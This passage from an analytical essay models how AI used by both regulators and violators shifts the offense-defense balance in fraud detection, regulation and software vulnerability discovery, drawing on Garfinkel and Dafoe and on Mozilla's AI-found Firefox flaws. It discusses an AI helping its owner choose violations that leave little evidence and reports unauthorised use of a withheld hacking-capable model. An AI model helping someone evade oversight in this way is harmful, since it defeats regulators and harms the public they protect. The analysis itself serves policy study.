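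Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption by comparing clients of Andersen, Enron's auditor, with other companies on eight measures of fraud or its likelihood in the years before the collapse. The clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. If the second assumption is wrong and some fraud stayed hidden, the true chance of detection is even lower than 33 percent. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That estimate is based on allegations that companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the executives intended to deceive anyone.

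At a one-third chance of detection, the fine must be at least twice the gain to meet the deterrence condition. Over the confidence interval, the minimum fine ranges from 1.2 to 3.2 times the gain.

The Andersen episode also suggests that most fraud stays hidden mainly because no one looks hard enough at what companies actually do. When the new auditors and others looked harder at particular companies, about three times as much fraud came out. The auditors did not need a list of previously unknown ways to commit fraud. Cheap AI could change how hard people look at companies' conduct.

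### Accomplices who might talk

Some fraud comes to light because an insider talks. In an earlier study of frauds that emerged at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, the same three economists found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' share was 41 percent in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers.

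If AI agents do the work that employees used to do, fewer people know about a fraud. If employees exposed 17 percent of detected frauds and nobody else would have found those, removing the employees lowers the chance of detection from one in three to about 28 percent and raises the fine needed to deter fraud from 2 to 2.6 times the gain. This probably understates the loss, since executives presumably abandon some frauds that too many people would have to know about.

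A second calculation accounts for how many people are involved. Suppose a fraud needs ten people, each with a 3 percent chance of talking in a given year, and the agency has a separate 10 percent chance of finding it by inspection. The total chance of detection is 34 percent. If AI agents replace eight of the ten people, it falls to 15 percent. To bring it back to 34 percent, the agency would have to raise its chance of finding the fraud by inspection from 10 to almost 30 percent.

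The people who disappear include honest employees as well as accomplices. A clerk who notices that an invoice doesn't match a delivery isn't involved in the fraud and has little reason to protect it. The agency also loses information about where to inspect. In the model by Che and colleagues, an agency that inspects only for immediate benefit gains from its data because it also receives tips, and that gain falls to zero as the tips do.

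AI agents can leave better evidence than people. An accomplice may misremember a conversation or deny it, while an agent's log can contain the owner's exact instructions and every step that followed. With access to such logs, an agency might learn more than it did from whistleblowers. But a company that runs the agents on its own computers also controls the logs, so the agency can rely on them only if someone outside the company can tell when logs are missing.

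### Acts that leave nothing to sample

Rarity doesn't always protect a violator. Suppose an executive tells a friend about a coming takeover in an unrecorded conversation, and the friend buys shares the next day, when millions of other purchases are made. To profit from the secret, the friend has to buy shares in that company before the announcement, so the regulator can limit its search to those purchases. If the friend's account is one of 200 that made unusually large purchases in that period, checking 190 of them at random gives the regulator a 95 percent chance of reaching it, though the regulator still has to recognise the purchase as illegal.

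An official who drops an inspection in return for a promised job leaves much less evidence. The dropped inspection is one decision among hundreds, the promise is spoken, and the job three years later may look like an ordinary career move. A random sample would probably miss the decision, and even a complete check of the files wouldn't reveal the promise. The agency therefore has to do the search that premise 2 describes. It has to imagine in advance how someone might make such a deal and then put an obstacle in the way, such as a second signature on every cancelled inspection or a waiting period before officials can join the companies they inspected.

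The same is true of the seizure of power described earlier, if the plotters can keep the preparations out of any record.

An AI that helps its owner choose a violation can favour those that leave little evidence, since it can estimate how much evidence an act will leave as well as the agency can. As agencies get better at checking records, the remaining violations should become rarer and harder to document. Many companies can't limit themselves to such violations, because the money they want to save comes from something they do every day.

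## How the balance shifts when both sides search harder

Premise 3 is that equally capable AI improves both searches equally. This premise matters most for acts that leave little to sample, because the agency then has to search for possible methods, as would-be violators do.

In economics, a contest success function gives the expected result of a contest based on how much each side invests. The function F(A, D) in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper is a general version, where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. One of the simplest versions gives the attacker an A/(A + D) chance of winning. Under this formula, the attacker wins half the time whether each side invests one unit or a thousand, so AI that multiplies both sides' investments equally doesn't change the odds.

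It gives that result because only the ratio between the investments matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a standard definition of the offense-defense balance contains the same assumption. If $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million of attack must just offset $2 million of defense. A search doesn't have to work like that, because the number of things to find may be limited.

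### Two searches for the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a piece of software with N flaws. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker gains from "zero days", the flaws that only the attacker knows about. The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none are left.

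Any flaw on the attacker's list has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defender missed. The attacker has A flaws on his list, so the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can be more than N. (The paper writes this as min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.)

Suppose there are 100 methods for buying a decision from an official, and the agency puts an obstacle in the way of each one it finds. If the company and the agency each find 10, the company can expect to know 9 that the agency missed. That number rises to a maximum of 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

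Better AI on both sides lengthens the company's list of methods but also raises the share of it that the agency has blocked. Doubling both searches from 10 methods to 20 raises the expected number of unblocked methods on the list from 9 to 16, while doubling them from 45 to 90 lowers it from about 25 to 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The balance can therefore move a long way in either direction even if Premise 3 is true and both sides find the same number of extra methods.

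Their other measure of the balance, the ratio of investments needed for a given level of success, changes in the same way. When the agency has found 50 of the 100 methods, the company needs to find two to expect that one of them is a method the agency missed. When the agency has found 90, the company needs to find ten, and when the agency has found 99, it needs to find all 100.

### If one method is enough

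The expected number of zero days is a sensible measure for an attacker who can use every flaw he finds, but the attacker in Premise 1 needs only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not calculate the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day, though it can be derived from their assumptions.

Suppose each side finds 99 of the 100 methods. The expected number known only to the company is 0.99, a small fraction of the peak. But the company still has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one method the agency missed, because the chance that both missed the same method is one in 100.

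| Methods found by each side, out of 100 | Expected number known only to the company | Chance that the company knows at least one the agency missed | Chance that a method picked at random from the company's list is one the agency missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 25 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90 | 9 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, equal growth eventually brings the company's chance down to zero, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result requires, but nearly all of the fall comes when the agency finds the last method. An agency that goes from 50 methods to 99 barely lowers the company's chance.

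The last column shows the opposite. At 99 each, at most one of the 99 methods on the company's list will get past the agency. If the company can't tell which one, it will guess right 1 percent of the time. That chance depends only on how much the agency has found, not on the length of the company's list, and it falls steadily from the start.

The outcome depends on whether the company can tell which methods are blocked. If the agency publishes its checks, the company's AI can rule out the blocked methods, and the third column applies. The same is true if the company can try methods without risk, as an attacker can with his own copy of a program. If the agency keeps its checks secret and a failed attempt leads to an investigation, the outcome is much closer to the last column. Secrecy therefore helps an agency more as its search gets better.

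The agency can also gain by searching more than the company. Suppose the company stops after finding 10 of 100 possible methods. If the agency finds 90, the company still has a 67 percent chance of knowing at least one that the agency missed. If the agency finds 99, that chance falls to 10 percent. So if the company can tell which methods the agency has missed, the agency can find nine times as many methods as the company and still lose more often than not.

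That 10 percent applies to one company. If a thousand companies each find 10 methods independently, about a hundred of them will find the one method the agency missed. The agency also has an advantage, because it can search once and use the results against all thousand companies, while each company must run its own search.

### When both sides use the same AI

The calculations so far assume that the two sides' finds are unrelated, which is hard to believe if they run the same model. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find flaws that are more alike than those found by people working in their own ways, and they show that more correlation between the two sides' finds favours the defender. In the extreme case, both sides find the same methods, so the company never knows one that the agency missed, however hard they search.

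Partial overlap helps the agency much less when a violator needs only one method. Suppose each side finds 50 methods out of 100, and the agency has found 90 percent of those on the company's list. The company is then expected to know 5 methods that the agency doesn't, compared with 25 if the overlap were at the chance level of 50 percent. But if the agency's misses are independent of each other, the company still has a 99.5 percent chance of knowing at least one such method. An overlap of 99 percent lowers that chance to about 40 percent, and it takes 99.9 percent to reach 5 percent. The measured rates at which separate searchers find the same software flaws are far too low, on their own, to make such a gap unlikely.

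Overlap can also arise because some methods are easier to find than others. Suppose both sides find the easiest methods first, and the company finds A methods while the agency finds D. The company then knows A − D methods that the agency missed, or none if the agency has found at least as many. At equal effort, the agency finds every method the company knows. If the company searches slightly further and finds 51 methods to the agency's 50, it knows one that the agency doesn't. A small difference in resources matters most in this case, so an agency that can't match the company's computing power should not count on correlation to protect it.

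The same model will also produce different lists if the two sides give it different information. The company knows which of its managers used to work at the agency and which official is looking for a new job. Methods that depend on such details may be easy for the company's AI to find and almost impossible for the agency's.

Correlation also makes it harder for the agency to estimate how many methods it has missed. The agency could run two independent searches and compare the lists. If each search finds 20 methods and 4 are on both lists, the second search found a fifth of the methods on the first list. It probably found about a fifth of all the methods too, so there are about 100 in total. But if the agency runs the same AI twice, the lists might share 18 methods, and the agency would conclude that only about 22 exist.

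### What defence needs in order to win

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from software to any contest with several lines of attack, and give four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling. Each condition has a counterpart in regulation.

| Condition | What it requires | In regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Local defence superiority | Where the defender's coverage is at its maximum, attacks achieve almost nothing. | Once the agency fully checks for a method, the method no longer pays. |
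| Saturation | Above some level of investment, the defender has maximum coverage of every line of attack. | With a large enough budget, the agency has a full check for every method. |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead of the defender somewhere. | With a smaller budget, the company probably knows a method that the agency doesn't check for. |
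| Aggregative success | The attack fails if it fails everywhere, and matters if it succeeds anywhere. | If every method fails there is no harm, and one working method does real harm. |

Gap exploitation is easy to accept, since it only requires that regulators with limited budgets miss some violations. Aggregative success also holds in most cases, though a single working method does much less harm when used by a small polluter than by officials who plan to take over a government.

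Local defence superiority can fail when an official examines a violation and doesn't recognise it, or when the fine is too small to matter. It can also be strong enough that the agency doesn't need full coverage, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows. The defender spreads its army evenly along ten points of a border. The attacker can concentrate its army anywhere, but needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four each, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five each, nothing gets through, although the defender has only half the force it would need to fill every point.

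Fines can have a similar effect in regulation. If the fine is large enough, a check that catches a method half the time is enough to stop a company from using it. The agency still has to check for every profitable method, but it can check for each one less thoroughly.

Saturation is the most doubtful of the four. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions for it when a defender of an AI system repeatedly looks for attacks and repairs what it finds. The number of possible attacks, N, must be finite. Each round of testing must have at least some fixed chance, ε, of finding each attack that remains open. Repairs must work, and later changes must not undo them. A given attack then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

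Suppose there are 100 methods of committing a violation, and an agency has a 5 percent chance of finding each remaining one in any month. After 45 months, about ten have not been found, and after 90 months, about one. It takes about 150 months to be 95 percent sure that none are left. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 50 percent, that takes only 11 months. With 10,000 methods and a 5 percent chance, the agency needs about 240 months instead of 150, so the size of the strategy space matters less than premise 2 suggests.

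The most important assumption is that every method keeps some chance of being discovered. If the agency's AI has a blind spot, ε is zero for the methods in it and the agency never finishes its search. A company with the same AI may have the same blind spot, but it can find those methods using what it knows about its own business.

The result also changes if the list keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can then cover every particular attack eventually, but some attack is always open. Other models of growing lists compare the two sides' speeds. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws that keep arriving and stay open until one side deals with them. When AI makes everything four times as fast for both attackers and defenders, the number of open flaws in the long run does not change, but it rises substantially when only the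 attackers use AI. This is the only result here that matches the weaker sense of step 4, in which equal AI neither closes nor widens the gap.

The balance depends on how fast defenders fix flaws as well as how fast they find them. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if the attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for organisations that find flaws faster than they can fix them. A regulator usually can't close a loophole as quickly as a software company can patch a flaw. It may have to consult the public, wait for a legislature or defend the new rule in court, and searching faster doesn't shorten those steps.

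### When every act needs its own check

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably doesn't follow the pattern at all. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender fires D interceptors, divided equally among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

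If both sides fire the same number, the exponent is one and the formula becomes Q × A × (1 − P), which grows in proportion to A. With interceptors that work 90 percent of the time and missiles that always hit if they survive, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors give one hit, and 1,000 against 1,000 give 100 hits. The number of hits never starts to fall, because each added interceptor has a new missile to stop. In principle the defender could fill the air around the ship with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that the interceptors would get in each other's way first.

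In the regulatory version, there are many separate filings, and each needs its own review. Suppose AI lets dishonest applicants send a grant office 1,000 false claims instead of 10, and the office's AI reviews each claim once and catches 90 percent of the false ones. The number that gets through rises from 1 to 100. To get back to 1, the office has to review every claim three times, which takes 3,000 reviews instead of the original 10. The three reviews also have to be independent, because the second and third add nothing if the same AI makes the same mistake each time. Correlation therefore hurts the defender here, even though it helps in the discovery model.

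A grant office that catches one false claim can look up everything else the applicant has sent, whereas a ship that destroys 900 missiles has done nothing to the other 100. If one company sends ten false claims, the chance that all ten get past a check that catches 90 percent of them is one in ten billion. The missile model therefore applies only in two cases. In the first, catching one act doesn't expose the others, either because different people are responsible or because the office can't connect the claims. In the second, the office rejects a false claim but does nothing else to the applicant. In both cases, equal AI on both sides favours the violators, and their advantage increases as both sides grow. An agency can often avoid these cases by requiring proof of identity or charging a penalty for each false claim.

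### Contests the defender must win everywhere

In the discovery model, the defender gains coverage by searching. In another group of models, each line of attack is a separate fight. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each of them, and the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

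A defender who wins each fight 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of holding all of 20 fronts, but only a 0.6 percent chance of holding all of 100. If holding all 100 is worth $1 million and holding only 99 is worth nothing, then defending them is worth about $6,000. To have a 90 percent chance of holding all 100, the defender would have to win each fight 99.9 percent of the time.

Most regulation doesn't fit the premise that a violator needs only one success while the defender must stop every attempt, because an agency that keeps most of the excess solvent out of a river has still largely protected it. The seizure of power does fit if capturing any one of several bodies is enough to escape prosecution, because each additional body is then another one the defenders must protect.

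Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, asks how AI investment affects such a defender. In his model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The odds of a successful attack equal the original odds times the strength of the attack, divided by one plus the effective defence. If the original odds are even and the agency invests enough to make the effective defence 9, the attacker's chance of success falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack and halves the effective defence, the chance rises to 27 percent. The more the agency has invested, the more the attacker can undermine, so part of the agency's spending gives the attacker a reason to spend more.

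Now suppose the agency has to divide its investment among ten fronts. If what it learns on one front is no use on the others, the attacker's chance on each front rises to 58 percent, and with enough fronts the agency's AI makes no difference. Bono's main result is that this disadvantage disappears if signals from each front fully inform the defence of the others. The attacker's chance would then stay at 27 percent however many fronts there were.

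For an agency, this means looking for evidence that many methods have in common. A bribe has to reach the official in some form, whichever decision is for sale, so checking officials' finances and later jobs covers many methods, including ones the agency never thought of. The pollution meter likewise covers many methods the solvent company might use. Bono notes that the most useful signals often come from other organisations, but that each organisation has too little reason to share its own. Agencies that oversee different industries have this problem if the same advisers sell one scheme in all of those industries.

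A system's design determines whether a defender faces many separate fronts or many layers that the attacker must get through one after another. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that computer security favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The first list includes the claim that attackers need to succeed only once, and the second includes the claim that they must get through all of the defences. After considering how AI might affect each argument, Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether it will help offence or defence. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* goes further and argues that the biggest misconception about this balance is the belief that it exists.

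### Whether the balance moves in practice

Models in which the balance swings from one side to the other have to account for a historical record that some people read as showing little change. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that there is little evidence of large shifts even after technological revolutions. One of his cases is computer security, where computing became about ten million times cheaper.

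*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains why shifts might be small. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers are worth. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it, which partly offsets the weapon's advantage.

This is a good reason to distrust predictions that assume nobody will respond to a new method of attack. It is less reassuring for a regulator. The navy owns the carriers and pays to defend them, while an environmental agency gets its budget from a legislature and doesn't bear the cost of a polluted river. The agency's budget may not rise when the threat does. And if the balance stayed level in the past because defenders spent more, that doesn't show it will stay level when both sides get the same AI and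 spend the same amount on it.

Past stability is also weak evidence of what happens near saturation, because few defenders have come close to finding everything. In the discovery model, when a defender and an equal attacker go from finding 1 percent of the flaws to finding 5 percent, the defender's position steadily worsens. It starts to improve only when each side finds half. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that software will pass that point as AI moves the search for flaws from sparse samples to dense coverage, and that defenders will come out ahead in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

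## Software vulnerabilities as a test of equal AI on both sides

The discovery model assumes that attackers and defenders search the same list of flaws, and software comes closest to meeting that assumption. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, run a private copy and search it with AI. Developers also publish the flaws they fix, which gives some numbers to compare with the theory, but only for defenders, since attackers don't publish what they find.

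### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Long before AI could search code well, security researchers disagreed about whether defenders ever find the flaws that attackers already know about. If they almost never do, a fix usually takes nothing away from attackers. A fix can even do harm, because it reveals a new flaw to attackers before many users have installed the fix.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, treated this as a cost calculation. If a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw and no attacker ever finds it, it does no damage. If an attacker does find it, he uses it in secret until it becomes public, and then other attackers use it too. Publishing the flaw therefore reduces damage on average only if

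p × (S + P) > P

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, S is the damage from secret use and P is the damage after publication. If secret use does a quarter as much damage as public use, p has to be above 80 percent.

To estimate p, Rescorla used a public database of flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and grouped them by the year they entered software. If researchers were using up the supply, they should have found fewer flaws from each group over time, but the rate fell significantly for only one of the four groups he examined. The data could not rule out a constant rate, which would mean that the supply was practically unlimited and p was close to zero. Even on assumptions that exaggerate the decline, people would take 2.5 to 3.5 years to find half of the flaws, finding 18 to 24 percent in the first year.

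*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses data from the attackers' side, a private group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stock. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. An attacker with ten such flaws would have a 94 percent chance that at least one lasts that long.

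One suggested reason for the low overlap is that people who hold exploits privately look for different flaws and use different methods than people who publish. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also shows how often flaws became public, not how often a rival government or criminal group held them.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often different people report the same flaw to developers. Of 1,798 serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser, 195 were reported by at least two separate parties. Their method probably misses some overlap, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer's fix has made it public.

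The lowest figure comes from a simulation by the bug-reporting company HackerOne with researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that the simulation found 9 percent overlap between attackers and defenders in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. These are model outputs, and Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that the model's makers had not published a formal paper on the method.

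| Source | What it compares | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | One group's secret flaws with flaws that others published | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Reports to a developer from separate parties | Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9% |
| HackerOne simulation | Attackers' stock with defenders' finds | 9% in young software, 0.8% in mature software |

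Even at the Android rate, the highest of these, an attacker with three flaws has a 99 percent chance of holding at least one that the defender hasn't found, if the overlaps are independent.

The HackerOne simulation also suggested that giving defenders better search tools could raise the overlap. Better tools depleted the attackers' stock of flaws much faster than payments to outsiders for reported flaws did.

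### What defenders found with frontier models

In April 2026 Mozilla, the organisation that develops Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws. Its previous monthly record was 76, set in March. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, which summarises an account by three Firefox developers, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws. Some of them were up to 20 years old.

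Outside researchers reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, and the rest came from other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds software random input to make it crash. This brings Mythos Preview's share of the total to roughly 73 percent.

Mozilla had earlier tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws, but those models only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The newer systems write a test for each suspected flaw and run it to see whether the flaw is real. Mozilla plans to run the same check on all new code before adding it to the browser. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a similar but smaller earlier effort at Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and fixed it before the new version came out.

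The Firefox search did not test equal AI on both sides, because Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public over its hacking abilities. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) dates the public launch of a comparable model to June, two months after that decision. The defenders' official head start was therefore short, and it may have been shorter in practice, since by early May there were reports that unauthorised users had got hold of Mythos Preview.

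### From sparse to dense sampling

One analyst has argued that results like Mozilla's mark a change from sampling code to examining whole programs. Until recently, attackers and defenders each had so few skilled people that they could examine only a small sample of the world's code. Because these samples were small and independent, they rarely overlapped, and defenders didn't know about most of the vulnerabilities attackers found. Fuzzing didn't change this much because people have to set it up separately for each program, and it had covered little of the code in many important programs. AI needs much less setup, so defenders can examine whole programs.

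If this is right, the old overlap rates are a poor guide to future ones, because overlap rises with the defender's coverage. If each side has independently found 75 percent of the flaws, about 19 of every 100 are known only to the attacker. That is below the discovery model's peak of 25 but still far more than the attacker needs.

The analyst guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. Much of that code had never been searched thoroughly, so no later model should find as many old flaws. Mozilla's developers also think the supply of flaws is limited. ETV Bharat's *Mozilla Uses Claude Mythos To Find Hundreds Of Bugs In Firefox Browser* (2026) reports that they think an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mythos found in Firefox. They expect the same to be true of flaws found by future models, because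 Firefox was designed in separate parts that people can reason about. They warn that this could change if AI writes code too complex for people to understand.

Later counts don't show that Firefox has run out of flaws. In September, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that updates to the two browsers had fixed dozens more, some of them critical. In November, OpenAI said that its own model had found another 81 in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*).

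These finds are compatible with the analyst's guess. If the 423 flaws fixed in April were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between 106 and 181 remained. But the guess covers only severe flaws, and some of the later finds may be in code that Mozilla added after April. The evidence therefore doesn't show that nearly all of Firefox's flaws have been found, or that the supply is inexhaustible.

The same figures can't show whether different models find the same flaws. Mozilla had fixed the flaws Mythos Preview found months before OpenAI announced its own, so a model searching an up-to-date Firefox could not have found them again. A fair comparison would run both models on the same old version. The analyst expects a high overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find when both use the same model on the same code. Attackers can reduce this overlap by concentrating on parts of a program that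 they know defenders' tools don't cover, as they already do with fuzzing.

### Why slow repairs matter

The analyst expects a bad transition in 2026 and 2027, before dense sampling pays off for defenders, because a fix protects only the people who install it. Everyone else is worse off, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Some factory equipment and household devices never receive updates.

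Ablon and Bogart found that it took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. A company that installs each fix 30 days after its release is exposed for 8 days if attackers need 22 days to build an exploit from the fix, and for 29 days if AI lets them build it in one. AI may soon be that fast, since OpenAI said that its model had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits.

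Majumdar and Chavan model how the speed of repair affects an attacker's decision to search. The defender first chooses two rates. The discovery rate is how fast it finds and removes a flaw that nobody has used yet, and the repair rate is how fast it shuts out an attacker who got in first. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put in. He makes no effort at all if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c

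where v is what he gains per unit of time inside the system, r is how fast a unit of effort finds flaws and c is what that unit costs. Because the two rates are multiplied together, either can make up for the other. If the right-hand side is 4, a defender can deter the attacker with a discovery rate of 4 and a repair rate of 1, with the reverse, or with 2 and 2.

If the product is less than the right-hand side, the attacker's chance of getting in is one minus the square root of the ratio of the product to the right-hand side. In Majumdar and Chavan's standard example, both rates are 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the chance is 50 percent. The same formula gives the effect of AI making some of this work four times as fast.

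| What AI speeds up fourfold | Discovery × repair | Needed to deter | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 50% |
| The attacker's search | 1 × 1 = 1 | 16 | 75% |
| Both sides' searches | 4 × 1 = 4 | 16 | 50% |
| Both sides' searches and the defender's repairs | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 | 0% |

In this model, equal AI for searching does not change the attacker's chance, and the defender gains only if AI also speeds up its repairs. In one of the paper's examples, where attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending all of its extra money on repair. The attacker's expected time inside the system is then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 when the defender can invest only in discovery.

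Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and they wrote about attacks on AI systems rather than browsers. The trade-off also depends on the attacker gaining more the longer he stays, which isn't true of a thief who copies a customer database and leaves.

A single repair can also cover flaws that nobody has found yet. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each round of testing hits one of them at random. Fixing them all one at a time takes about 519 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into ten families of ten, and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29. Mozilla benefited from this kind of repair when a design change it had made years earlier blocked some of the AI's attempts to break out of the area where Firefox isolates websites.

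### Organisations that adopt late

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern requires defenders to keep investing as attackers do. Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations don't. They contrast companies such as Google, which search for flaws in other people's software as well as their own, with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

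Neglecting security may have been a reasonable choice for many of these firms, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. The dense-sampling analyst gives figures that fit this explanation. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 had the highest severity rating, but the US cybersecurity agency added about 240 flaws that year to its list of flaws that attackers had used.

Suppose that breaking into a small firm costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and brings in $2,000 on average, so he doesn't try. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect this to happen to a large share of the economy, and expect many firms to spend more on defence only after an attack has hurt them.

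They also think that catching up with today's best practice won't be enough, because AI will let attackers build exploits faster. When the typical exploit took 22 days to build, a firm that installed every fix after two weeks was protected before the exploit was ready. If attackers need only one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days.

Murphy and Stone based this forecast on survey data and the economics of crime, before Mythos Preview existed. It is consistent with the prediction that defenders will win at the frontier. Mozilla may find nearly every flaw in Firefox while a hospital that runs a two-year-old copy becomes easier to attack with each fix that Mozilla publishes. The hospital's situation resembles the row of the table in which only the attacker's search speeds up.

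### What carries over to regulation

A company and its regulator can both read the text of a rule, just as attackers and defenders can both read Firefox's code. But the regulator rarely has the same access to facts about the company, such as who owns the land next to its plant. A regulator that searches the text alone will find loopholes that work for almost anyone and miss those that depend on one company's circumstances.

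Neither side can test a legal scheme as easily as Mozilla can test a suspected flaw. Mozilla's system determines within one run whether a flaw is real, while a court may take years to decide whether two half-plants count as one plant. An agency's AI may therefore produce the kind of false alarms that made Mozilla's early attempts useless, and people will have to sort through them. The company has a similar problem, because it can't privately try its scheme on a judge the way a hacker can try an exploit on his own copy of the software until it works.

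Repair takes longer when it requires changing a rule. Suppose a software developer can close a flaw in two weeks and an agency needs two years to change a regulation. The developer's repair rate is then 52 times the agency's, and by Majumdar and Chavan's condition the agency would have to discover schemes 52 times as fast to deter the same company. This applies to loopholes, which the agency has to close by changing the regulation's wording. A company that hides excess releases is already breaking the rule, so the agency can order it to stop as soon as it has proof.

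A new rule also has an advantage over a software update, because it binds every company from the same date, while some users fail to install an update. In regulation, the enforcers are more likely to be the ones who adopt new tools late. If fifty local agencies enforce the same cap and five still check reports by hand, a company choosing where to build its next plant can pick a site overseen by one of those five.

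Mozilla's developers can expect to run low on old flaws because the code they are searching changes only when they change it. A company can set up a new subsidiary, contract or product at any time, and each may create a new way around the rule. It can also respond to a fix by altering its scheme slightly. New features bring new flaws to Mozilla's code too, but Mozilla owns the code and can check every change before users receive it. An environmental agency usually sees a chemical company's new arrangement only after the company has started to use it.

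## When closing one loophole opens another

Saturation is possible only if the methods eventually run out, and a regulated company can often create more. Suppose a company can try to get around the solvent cap by combining any five of twenty ordinary legal and accounting devices, such as a lease, a subsidiary or a service contract. That gives 15,504 combinations, and a twenty-first device invented by lawyers would add 4,845 more. Most would be useless, but the agency can't write a separate check for each one.

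Redesign means changing a detected violation just enough that the agency has to detect it again. It helps against an agency that looks for particular methods or a rule whose wording the company can evade, but not against a meter in the outflow pipe.

### What a company does after a sanction

In older models of inspection, detection usually settles the matter. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period, and the game ends when a visit coincides with a violation. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, let the game continue:

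1. The regulator commits to a detection technology.
2. The firm chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct.
3. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm either stops or pays to redesign it.
4. The regulator has to detect the redesigned violation afresh, and the firm then faces the choice in step 3 again.

The regulator's commitment in step 1 removes the problem that Che and colleagues found, in which plants cheat because they know the agency will cut inspections when most plants comply, so if enforcement still fails here, there must be another reason.

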